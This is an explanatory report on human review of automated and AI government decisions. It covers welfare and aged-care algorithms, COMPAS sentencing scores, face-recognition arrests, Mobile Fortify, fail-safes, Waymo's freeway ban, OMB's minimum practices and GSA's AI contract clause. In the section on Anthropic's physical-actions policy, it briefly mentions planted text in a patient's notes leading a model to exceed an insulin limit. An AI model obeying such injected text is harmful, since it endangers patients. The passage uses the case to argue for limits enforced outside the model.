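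According to Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers benefits*, an official recorded that the job seeker had failed to meet her obligations without a good excuse, and the system then cancelled the payment at once. But nobody decided the second question, whether cancellation was appropriate. The ordinary payment for a single person is below the poverty line, so these job seekers were in much the same position as the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*.

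In aged care, the law removed the human decision. Assessors interview older people and enter their answers into a tool, whose algorithms determine the level of funding and, for care at home, the priority. The assessors have no power to override the result, even if they think it is clinically inappropriate. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* describes a Senate hearing at which the independent senator David Pocock asked what the point of the assessors was.

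The Senate passed a bill in July 2026 to restore human override, but the House of Representatives rejected it. AAP's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, denied that the system contained any artificial intelligence. His denial doesn't justify leaving out human review, since averaging and matching wage records don't need AI either. In October, the Ombudsman recommended letting officials replace inappropriate results. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the government plans a narrower form of review, for exceptional circumstances, from January 2027.

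In September 2026, Australia still had no general statute on automated government decisions, although the royal commission had recommended that the government consider one. A review for *Use of automated decision making by government*, by the Attorney-General's Department, found 46 instances of separate legislation authorising automation, with uneven safeguards. OPC, which drafts federal bills, states in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that a system needs express authority in legislation to make a statutory decision. Its earlier guidance, *Automated decision making* (2025), warns that Senate committees will check whether a bill automates decisions that need judgement, such as whether someone has made "reasonable efforts".

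On 7 September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to set one standard for the whole federal government. According to OPAX's summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would generally prevent the automation of discretionary judgements and would require a human override for high-risk uses, along with notice, explanations and a public register. Few private members' bills become law. In July, Pollock (2026) reported in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* that the government was working on its own framework, led by the Attorney-General. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change to the Privacy Act will require organisations covered by the Act to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they automate, but it does not create a right to a human decision.

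### Risk scores in court

In criminal cases a judge already makes the decision, so the dispute is about how much an algorithm may influence her. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Prosecutors also linked him to a drive-by shooting, but he denied taking part. The judge referred to his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the tool's maker kept its method secret.

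In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, finding that the judge had other reasons for it. But the court set conditions on later use. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not determine whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing the scores must also warn her that:

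- the method is a trade secret
- the tool compares offenders with a national sample, and nobody had validated it for Wisconsin
- some studies suggest that it may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk
- its owners must keep monitoring and adjusting it as populations change

A judge who reads the warnings learns to be careful with a score of, say, eight out of ten, but not how far to discount it. The requirement for independent reasons has the same weakness as the federal hiring test, because a judge who has seen a high score can usually find something else in the record to justify a longer sentence.

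Bail decisions, in which a court decides whether to release a defendant before trial, make it easier to study whether judges improve on algorithms. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined a court where judges could override an algorithm's recommendations. Nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved if released, but the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the defendants whom more lenient judges released. They then compared each judge's results with the algorithm's at the same release rate.

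About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The better judges seemed to rely more on relevant information the algorithm lacked, and reacted less strongly to recent dramatic events.

A later randomised trial points the other way. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed about 1,900 first court appearances in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial randomised whether the judge saw a risk score. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail significantly more accurate, but replacing the judge with the score or a language model would have made those decisions worse.

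The Dane County score is a simple points system, and the language model was much weaker than those of late 2026, so the result is little evidence of what a current model could do. The two studies also used different measures and courts, and together they don't support a general rule that judges should always follow the score or always be free to ignore it. A court could run the Angelova comparison on its own judges and show them the results, which might help more than another warning on the report.

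Both studies judge decisions mainly by whether defendants miss court or face new charges, which leaves out some of what the law requires judges to consider. For example, a judge might release a mother against the algorithm's advice because detention would put her children in care. That decision may be right even if it raises the measured error rate.

### Decision, review and appeal

People who demand "a human in the loop" may mean any of three protections. In a *human decision*, a person weighs the evidence and determines the outcome. In a *human review*, a person examines an outcome that another person or an AI system has proposed or reached. An *appeal* is a review that the affected person starts and can usually add evidence to. The sources differ on which of these protections they require and when.

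| Source | What it requires | When |
|---|---|---|
| *Goldberg* | A decision by an impartial official after an oral hearing, if the recipient asks | Before welfare stops |
| *Mathews* | Reasons and a chance to reply in writing, then an appeal with a hearing | Reply before payments stop, hearing after |
| Michigan's unemployment law | A human decision on intent | Before a finding of fraud |
| *Loomis* | A human decision with independent reasons | At sentencing |
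| Australia's 2022 job seeker law | A decision that considers the person's circumstances | Before a payment is reduced or cancelled |
| GDPR Article 22 | Human intervention on request, where the law permits a solely automated decision | Usually after |
| OMB's 2025 memorandum | Human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | After an adverse decision |

*Goldberg* doesn't expressly require a human decision-maker, which nobody needed to specify in 1970. An AI system can now listen to a recipient, ask questions and write out its reasons, so an agency might argue that it satisfies the opinion's wording. But the system could hardly be impartial in the Court's sense if the same model had proposed ending the benefits.

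### Is there a right to a human decision?

Citron mainly proposes better procedures for automated decisions. She says agencies should keep records that show how a system reached each result, and hearing officers should explain in detail how far they relied on the system. She also opposes automating decisions that call for discretion. The case for having a person decide assumes that the facts that make an outcome unfair are often ones no programmer anticipated. For example, a job seeker may have missed an appointment because her violent former partner was waiting outside the building. Someone must be able to hear her explanation, see why it matters and change the result.

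Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy the people who judge others should themselves be liable to judgement. An official who stops someone's benefit could one day need one, while a machine never could. On this view, even a perfectly accurate machine would lack the liability to judgement that a human judge has.

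In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq considers arguments from accuracy, participation, the giving of reasons and the effects on society, and finds that none supports a general right to a human decision. Human officials also make mistakes, discriminate and give poor reasons, and busy officials may never hear the person affected. Huq argues that in many cases people would gain more from a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that its operators have tested for accuracy and bias and that a court can examine.

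Much of this disagreement is about facts. An agency could take 500 successful appeals and count how many succeeded because of information missing from the original file. If only five did, the argument from unforeseen facts would be weak for that benefit, and better data would prevent most errors. If 200 did, the agency would need someone or something able to consider such information. It could then have officials and a current AI system separately decide the same recorded hearings, and ask a panel to judge the results without knowing which decisions came from the AI. Huq's case is probably stronger now than in 2020, because a language model can now take in an explanation that fits none of the boxes on a form.

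Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's objection doesn't depend on accuracy, so such a test would not settle it. An agency could let claimants choose between a quick hearing with an AI system and a slower one with an official. Their choices would show how much they value being heard by a person, although a claimant with no money for rent isn't free to wait for the slower hearing.

Huq's proposal also depends on agencies doing the testing, and their record is poor. The Australian aged care department cited 22,000 live trials of its tool's questions, but the Ombudsman replied that they involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The Ombudsman did not test the results either, so nobody has published how often the tool is wrong. An agency that wants to drop hearings on grounds of accuracy should first have to publish its error rates for each group of claimants, and repeat the tests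 whenever the system or the law changes. A basic check takes little work. If Michigan had investigated a random 20 of its fully automatic fraud findings, about 17 would have been false.

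## Public safety: policing, emergencies and machines that can injure

The time available for human review varies much more in public safety than in benefits decisions, where an office can usually keep paying someone while an official checks the facts. Police can often check further before they arrest a suspect. But a system controlling a gas valve or a driverless car may have less than a second to act, and waiting for a person's approval could cause an injury. Public safety rules therefore have to cover both coercion, which a person can review beforehand, and physical control that is often too fast for such review.

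### How a face match becomes an arrest

In a typical face-recognition search, a detective uploads an image of an unknown person, often a frame from a security camera. Software turns the face into a list of numbers and compares it with the list for each photo in a database of, for example, driving licence photos. The software returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity. An analyst picks one or rejects them all. The detective may then show the chosen photo to a witness and ask a judge for an arrest warrant.

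Face recognition software can return similar faces whether or not the culprit is in the database. If it confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons, a search of ten million photos will produce about ten innocent lookalikes. A larger database makes the problem worse, because the closest wrong match will look more like the culprit.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and young daughters on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. A facial recognition search had matched a poor security image to his old driving licence photo. A detective put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had seen the thief only on video. She picked Williams. Several people had considered the match before the arrest, but they were all judging the same resemblance.

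The city settled his lawsuit in June 2024, paying $300,000 and agreeing to new rules, according to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face-recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows one. They need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before they show the person's photo to a witness. The city also agreed to train its officers and to audit cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain a warrant.

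Some invented figures show why the order of these steps matters. Suppose 60 searches each produce a lead, and 40 leads point to the culprit and 20 to a lookalike. Witnesses pick out 60% of the culprits, but also 40% of the lookalikes because of the resemblance. That leaves 24 right identifications and eight wrong ones, so 75% are right, compared with 67% before the line-up. If detectives instead check phone records, which place 80% of the culprits but only 5% of the lookalikes near the shop, 32 right leads and one wrong one remain, so 97% are right. The phone records help more because they don't depend on what anyone looks like.

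### The European two-person rule

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system to identify people at a distance may not act on an identification until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. These people must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as passport gates. It takes effect on 2 December 2027, along with the other duties for listed high-risk uses.

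The requirement has a large exception. EU or national law can lift it for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and those are the fields in which a false match is most likely to deprive someone of their liberty. The Act still bans most live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as the search for a missing person. When police use face recognition to search recorded footage, they may not make a decision that adversely affects someone's legal position based solely on the system's output.

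The value of a second checker depends on who the checkers are and what they see. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave people the kind of candidate list that face recognition software produces. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Experience without training was evidently not enough, since passport officers who used the software in their daily work did no better than students. Specially trained examiners outperformed both groups by about 20 percentage points.

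A second checker helps less when both checkers compare the same two photos, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 30% of lookalikes. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only 9%, but if the second accepts 80% of the lookalikes that fooled the first, both will confirm 24%. A police force would gain more from one trained examiner and a separate investigator who looks for other evidence, although the Act's wording requires only two confirmations of the identification.

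### Mobile Fortify

Immigration officers using the phone app Mobile Fortify get a result while the person is standing in front of them, whereas detectives usually have days to investigate a theft. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), has used the app since 20 May 2025. According to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, the app captures faces, fingerprints and identity documents and sends them to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose systems compare them with government records. The app then displays possible matches with biographical details. ICE did not train, test or evaluate the matching models.

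The app's databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images, and officers have used them while detaining American protesters and suspected undocumented immigrants, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). If a search covered all those images, software that confused two strangers only once in a billion comparisons would still return about one false match per search.

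404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports, citing a CBP official's testimony, that the app gave two different wrong names for the same detained woman during an immigration raid. ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status, although the department's inventory calls them possible matches. In this case the conflicting names revealed an error, but an officer who scans a face only once has no second result to compare.

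*Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, an opinion article by Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), describes the app's use in the federal campaign in Minnesota early in 2026. The City of Minneapolis estimates that the campaign led to 4,000 arrests. That figure covers the whole campaign, so it doesn't show how many arrests followed a scan.

DHS classes the app as high-impact, so OMB's minimum safeguards apply. In January 2026, eight months after ICE began using it, ICE's entry still listed the following as in progress:

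- testing before deployment
- the impact assessment and its independent review
- monitoring for harm
- a fail-safe
- a way for people to appeal

The deadline to comply or stop using the app was 3 April. DHS had posted no update when FedScoop published *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. In a later version of the entry, dated 12 June, DHS reported that ICE has "sufficient monitoring protocols" but gave no monitoring results or accuracy rate, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). ICE may have completed the safeguards on time and reported them late, but its officers used the app for more than a year before DHS reported that the monitoring was in place. The department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in its AI directive, according to Wilkinson's *What’s new in Homeland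 Security’s updated AI policy* (2026).

An earlier DHS policy barred officers from using face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement, according to EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025). Detroit has a similar rule. EPIC, citing the privacy document for ICE's Mobile Fortify app, also notes that the people scanned can't opt out and that DHS keeps their data for 15 years, even if they are US citizens.

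ICE also plans to give a similar app to local police who work on its behalf. The app would compare a face with more than 250 million government records, according to Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026). Cox (2026) reports in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that more than a thousand agencies might get it. Local officers may never have handled an immigration file, which makes them less likely to catch a wrong match.

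A street stop leaves less time than a theft investigation, but it rarely has to end within a minute. Before detaining someone, the officer could compare fingerprints, check documents and call a trained examiner who has access to the immigration file. If 2% of 1,000 matches were wrong, a ten-minute check of each match would take 167 hours and could spare up to 20 people a wrongful detention. That is about eight hours per person, probably less than the government spends on detaining and releasing each of them. The officer can't wait if the person has drawn a weapon, but then the officer is justified in acting because of the weapon, not the match.

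### When waiting for a person causes the harm

OMB requires human oversight of high-impact AI, but it recognises that it would not be "practicable" to make a person approve the activation of a safety mechanism that has to prevent an immediate harm. An agency using such a mechanism must still decide who oversees it and who is accountable for it. Where practicable, the agency must also provide "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm".

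A *fail-safe* is a design that puts equipment into a harmless condition when something breaks. For example, air pressure keeps a train's brakes released, so a burst hose stops the train. A fail-safe matters most in systems such as fire protection, traffic control and critical infrastructure, which are on OMB's presumed high-impact list.

Suppose an AI system in a government laboratory shuts off the gas when it detects a leak. Of its 20 shutoffs a year, 19 are false alarms that each waste $2,000 of work, for a total of $38,000. If a technician had to confirm each alarm first, the gas would flow for another three minutes. If that delay added a 5% chance of a $10 million explosion during the one real leak, its expected cost would be $500,000, so the laboratory should let the system act and have someone examine the false alarms afterwards.

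That result depends on the shut-off being harmless, which isn't true of every automatic safety action. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when it calculated a risk of stalling. It could act on readings from a single sensor, and faulty readings led to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The pilots had the authority to switch the system off, but Boeing had left it out of their manuals and they had very little time to work out what was happening. An agency that relies on OMB's allowance should therefore also test what happens when its mechanism acts in error.

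*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and other agencies, covers the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and power stations. It advises operators to keep people responsible for decisions, to ensure that the plant can keep running safely if the AI fails, and not to use large language models for safety decisions. A model can still be useful in such a plant, for example by predicting from vibration data that a pump will fail next month, which gives engineers time to inspect it.

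Emergency dispatch is also on the EU's high-risk list, and a dispatcher has perhaps a minute to assess a call. In Copenhagen, researchers tested software that analyses calls for signs of cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, the software recognised 84% of cases and dispatchers recognised 73%. Blomberg and colleagues (2021) then ran a randomised trial, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services*. Among 654 confirmed cases that the software had flagged, dispatchers who saw its alert recognised 93% and those who didn't recognised 91%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

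So adding an alert to a busy dispatcher's screen may do little, even if the software is good. A control room could let a strong alert trigger an ambulance dispatch immediately, while the dispatcher keeps questioning the caller and can recall the ambulance. Only a person should be able to downgrade a call. An ambulance on its way to a false alarm is unavailable to anyone else, so a control room with few ambulances would need a higher alert threshold.

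### Six kinds of physical action

The most specific rules on machines that an AI model controls come from a supplier, Anthropic. The 2026 version of its *Usage Policy* has a category called "High-risk Physical Actions", which covers hardware that acts on a model's output without human approval and can do any of six things. The examples and limits in the table are illustrations and don't come from the policy.

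| What the hardware can do | Example | A limit that doesn't depend on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Move through space that people share | Delivery robot in a hospital | Bumper switch that cuts the motor |
| Apply force that could injure | Arm that lifts pallets | Torque limit, and a gate that stops the arm when it opens |
| Control hazardous energy or materials | Industrial oven | Thermal cut-out |
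| Act on the human body | Insulin pump | Maximum dose per hour |
| Control safety systems | Fire doors | Handle that always opens the door from inside |
| Run an industrial process | Milk pasteuriser | Valve that sends back milk below the safe temperature |

The policy sets three conditions for these uses. A qualified person must be able to observe the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. The equipment, or a controller separate from the model, must also enforce any operating limits, such as those on speed, force, temperature or dose.

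The last condition probably does the most good. A customer could instruct the model never to give more than ten units of insulin, but the model might misread the instruction, or someone might plant text in a patient's notes that causes the model to ignore it. A pump that physically can't deliver more than ten units would stay within the limit whatever command the model sent. If the model sent a dangerous command once in 10,000 times and the separate limit failed once in 1,000, both would fail together about once in ten million times, provided the failures were independent.

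Such limits can't catch a harmful action within the permitted range. Eight units of insulin may be right for a patient who just ate lunch but dangerous for one who skipped it. For that kind of error, the hospital needs testing, a glucose sensor with an alarm, or a nurse who approves the dose.

The customer also has to work out what a safe state is for its equipment, because stopping isn't always safe. A pallet arm can stop as long as it doesn't drop the pallet, but a drone that switches off its motors can fall on people below, and a patient who needs insulin can't go without it for long. The policy therefore lets equipment "hold a safe state" instead of stopping. It also excludes some cases, including household devices whose worst outcome is discomfort, equipment that only monitors, and commands that a qualified person reviews before a machine carries them out. For example, a factory that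 has an engineer check the cutting path before a milling machine starts doesn't need the other controls.

The condition about the observer is the weakest of the three, because people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her. The operator, who could have braked at any time, was looking down at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. Anthropic's policy doesn't limit how many machines one person may watch, so a customer could meet its wording with one supervisor for 40 robots.

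### Restricting where a machine may operate

Waymo's remote staff can advise a driverless taxi that requests help, but they don't steer it. At 65 miles an hour a car covers about 95 feet a second, so it would travel about 285 feet before a person who needed three seconds to understand the camera picture could respond. Even if nobody can review each driving decision, a regulator can still decide where the cars may drive.

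California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several cars entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

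Fortune also reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. In that analysis, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Although the analysis is the company's own, the difference is too large to dismiss, and banning the cars everywhere would probably cause more injuries than it prevented.

The figure is weaker evidence about freeways, because Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and most of the miles were probably on ordinary streets. Freeway crashes also happen at higher speeds, and a closed lane may have workers on foot in it. Even 270 million miles is a small sample for deaths, since American drivers have roughly one per 100 million miles. They would average about three over that distance, and a difference of one or two could easily be luck.

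If Waymo's safety advantage does carry over to freeways, banning its cars from them puts passengers at greater risk, because they will make the same trips with human drivers. A narrower rule might have kept the cars off stretches with active roadworks, but it would work only if the cars could reliably recognise roadworks or receive accurate notice of them, and the incidents suggest that they couldn't. A temporary freeway ban makes sense until Waymo can show, in tests that include closures and police cordons, that it has fixed the fault.

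### Days, minutes or milliseconds

The safeguard should depend on how long people have before the harm occurs.

| Time available | Main safeguard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Days | A qualified person decides, using evidence that doesn't come from the AI | Arrest after a face-recognition search |
| Minutes | The system may take the protective step, and a person on duty can reverse it and must approve anything harsher | Ambulance dispatch |
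| Milliseconds | Limits on place, speed and force, enforced outside the model and tested in advance, with review of incidents afterwards | Gas shut-off, driverless car |

The evidence is weakest for the middle row. The Copenhagen trial shows that an alert alone may not change what a dispatcher does, but the trial didn't test automatic dispatch, so a control room should try it on a small scale first. In the bottom row, people make the important judgements in advance, when an engineer sets the maximum dose or a regulator opens a road. They have plenty of time for those judgements and should treat them as top-row decisions.

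An organisation shouldn't be able to move a decision down the table by choosing to hurry. A decision about a gas valve has to be made before an explosion can happen, but in most street stops the only time pressure is the officer's wish to move on to the next person. Unless someone is in danger, a face match on a phone belongs in the top row, with the detective's search.

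## How agency rules and purchasing contracts require review

A government controls its own use of AI through internal rules, which bind its officials, and contracts, which bind its suppliers. Suppose a federal agency buys a system based on a large language model to recommend which housing loan applications to refuse. An internal rule can require a loan officer to read each application before the agency refuses it, but can't make the supplier show which documents the model used. A contract can require this, but it doesn't let the supplier control how many files the loan officer must read in a day.

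### Seven practices for high-impact uses

OMB's 2025 memorandum requires agencies to follow seven minimum practices for each high-impact use:

1. Test the system before deployment against the results expected in real use. An agency without access to the code or data must test from outside, for example by sending the system questions and studying its answers.
2. Complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on the public. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
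3. Monitor the system for harm and for changes in how people use it.
4. Train and assess the staff who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight suitable for the use, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Most of these practices are meant to find faults in the system as a whole. Only oversight and appeals concern the individual applicant, and neither clearly requires a loan officer to decide before the agency sends a refusal. The agency could let the system issue refusals, have a supervisor watch the monthly totals and review appealed cases. It could argue that this oversight is "suitable", even though someone else may have bought the house by the time a family wins its appeal.

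The signature on the impact assessment is also a weak check. OMB wants officials at "the lowest appropriate level" to accept risks, and encourages agencies to choose people who are accountable for the programme's results. In the loan office, that could be a manager whose targets depend on faster decisions. That manager must receive the independent reviewer's comments, but the reviewer has no veto under the memorandum.

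### Stopping, piloting and waiving

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the seven practices in place or safely stop the use. OMB can demand evidence of compliance, but the memorandum sets no penalty for agencies that do not comply.

Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable and, where possible, give people enough notice to choose whether to take part. OMB sets no maximum size or length for a pilot. If the loan system recommends 200 refusals a month and 5% are wrong, a six-month pilot that follows its recommendations will wrongly refuse 60 families. A safer pilot would measure the system's accuracy by hiding its recommendations from the loan officers, letting them decide every case, and comparing the results afterwards.

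The chief AI officer can grant a waiver only after finding, from a written assessment of the specific system in its context, that complying would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency that had lost most of its reviewers might rely on the second ground, although a staff shortage is also a reason to use the system for fewer decisions.

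The officer can't delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year, and must reassess it if the conditions of use change significantly. The agency has 30 days to report the waiver to OMB with its scope, justification and evidence, and must publish a summary as far as the law allows. An agency that wants to avoid the practices has little reason to ask for a waiver, because the other ways of avoiding them take less work. A pilot needs a certificate, and relabelling a use as not high-impact needs a written notice to the chief AI officer.

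### What agencies had done by the deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the April deadline and compared some of their answers with their published inventories.

| Agency | What it reported | What was missing or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | All safeguards in place for its one high-impact use, which removes personal details from records | It had paused or stopped any use that fell short |
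| Veterans Affairs | Compliance details for 90 deployed high-impact uses | It had retired four others or returned them to development |
| NASA | Proper guardrails for its one high-impact use | Its inventory showed unfinished monitoring and no independent review |
| State | No uses shut down | It had retired one high-impact pilot, and gave no details of an appeal process for its other two high-impact uses |
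| Environmental Protection Agency | Still confirming the status of its uses | Its one deployed high-impact use didn't meet every requirement |
| Energy | No reply | It had relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | No uses stopped for non-compliance | Its inventory gave no risk levels |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No reply | No updated inventory |

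The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses. An inspector general later disputed the Small Business Administration's conclusion.

The deadline made some agencies act. Veterans Affairs withdrew four high-impact uses and published details of the rest. Self-reporting has limits, though. NASA's spokesperson described guardrails that the agency's own inventory listed as incomplete. Even a complete inventory entry would show only that the agency had a review process, because OMB doesn't require agencies to publish how many errors their reviewers catch.

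FedScoop found almost no waivers. In one, the Department of Energy's chief AI officer waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The tool didn't need a waiver, because the department had classed it as not high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries expects waivers to become more common. He also pointed out that agencies had been working on similar requirements since the 2024 memorandum.

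A funding lapse had limited DHS's operations for more than 50 days, which gave it at least a partial excuse. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution didn't accept that excuse, because the department had known about the deadline for a year.

### The Homeland Security directive

DHS replaced its internal AI directive in September 2026 and quietly released the new one the following month. Wilkinson reports that the chief AI officer can now waive the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. One ban covers improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals".

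Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the officer can lift a ban without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, without notifying Congress or the public, and without setting an expiry date. He said that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, thinks a capable official could explain away any conflict.

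The critics' point is strongest for the rules that exist only in the department's own directive. If the officer waives one of OMB's seven practices, government-wide policy still requires the waiver to rest on one of OMB's two grounds, and it also requires a yearly certification, a report within 30 days and a public summary. OMB has no list of banned uses, so none of these conditions applies when the officer lifts the department's ban on mass monitoring. Other laws may still forbid the monitoring, but the public might never learn that the department had lifted its own ban.

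In September, ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that would let the agency monitor a million people and identify possible crime or fraud before it happens. An ICE spokesperson told Wilkinson that the agency's AI use is subject to "applicable governance, use-case documentation, and reporting requirements", and that its information office will check any AI used under the contract against the directive. The objection remains, because a use with a waiver would also comply with the directive.

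Bowman also raised a problem with sharing AI models and code between parts of the department, which the directive encourages. If one office tests a model for sorting travellers' complaints and another adopts it to choose whom to investigate, the original privacy and civil rights analysis may no longer fit. OMB's rule on significant changes of purpose should require a new assessment, but only if the second office recognises that the purpose has changed.

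Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. In February the Government Accountability Office found that the department's January inventory contained the required information, though the entries give little detail about how immigration enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes. In October, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that DHS and ICE had not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) adds that the department keeps some tools out of the high-impact class by pointing to human review.

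### What OMB tells agencies to put in contracts

An agency can't meet all seven practices without its supplier's help. The loan officer needs to see the documents behind a refusal to review it, and the agency needs permission and technical access to test the system. OMB's main memorandum only recommends suitable contract terms. For example, it advises agencies to test products in real-world conditions and make sure that suppliers haven't trained them on the test data, which would inflate their scores.

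OMB's companion memorandum on purchasing, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), requires an agency to consider early in a purchase whether the system is likely to have high-impact uses. If so, the contract must let the agency carry out the minimum practices, including regular testing and monitoring after the purchase. The memorandum covers new solicitations since October 2025 and later renewals, so an older contract may lack these terms until it is renewed. The memorandum doesn't supply a standard clause on human review.

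### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, so its clauses can apply to suppliers across the government. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), would have given the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". Similar wording was at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The draft would also have barred the system from refusing to produce an output because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", and would have overridden any conflicting supplier terms. If a supplier's terms required a qualified person to review loan refusals, the supplier might therefore have been unable to enforce those terms against the agency.

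The same draft would have made review easier for an agency that wanted it. It would have required suppliers to provide "a means for the Government to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". A system that reasoned in steps, searched for information or acted as an agent would have had to summarise the steps it took and identify its sources, with direct links and relevant excerpts. The links would probably help the loan officer most, because she could open the payslip herself instead of relying on the model's summary of its own work, which can repeat its mistakes.

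GSA rewrote the clause after industry objected. According to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, the June draft dropped two parts of the March draft: the "any lawful" licence and the ban on systems refusing requests because of suppliers' policies. The new draft let the government use the system only for the purposes and scope of work in the contract. It kept the oversight provisions, and the system's summary of its steps had to be auditable. The law firm Venable (2026) called the new licence terms much improved, but warned suppliers that other government contractors could automatically use their systems too.

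The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which changes its purchasing rules immediately, with formal rulemaking to follow. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. The government may test a model with automated assessments and may suspend its use "at any time" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed its performance problems. The supplier has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes outputs less accurate. If a model recommends 200 refusals a month, nearly 50 could go out within those seven days.

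The clause leaves human review to the agency. Both drafts required suppliers to make oversight possible, but neither required an official to review the AI's output before acting on it. Neither Will's account of the final text nor the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes such a duty. According to Wiley, suppliers must provide guidance, documentation and technical capability where compliance depends on how the agency sets up the model. This support could help an agency build a review process, but the duty to have one comes from OMB's memorandum or another law.

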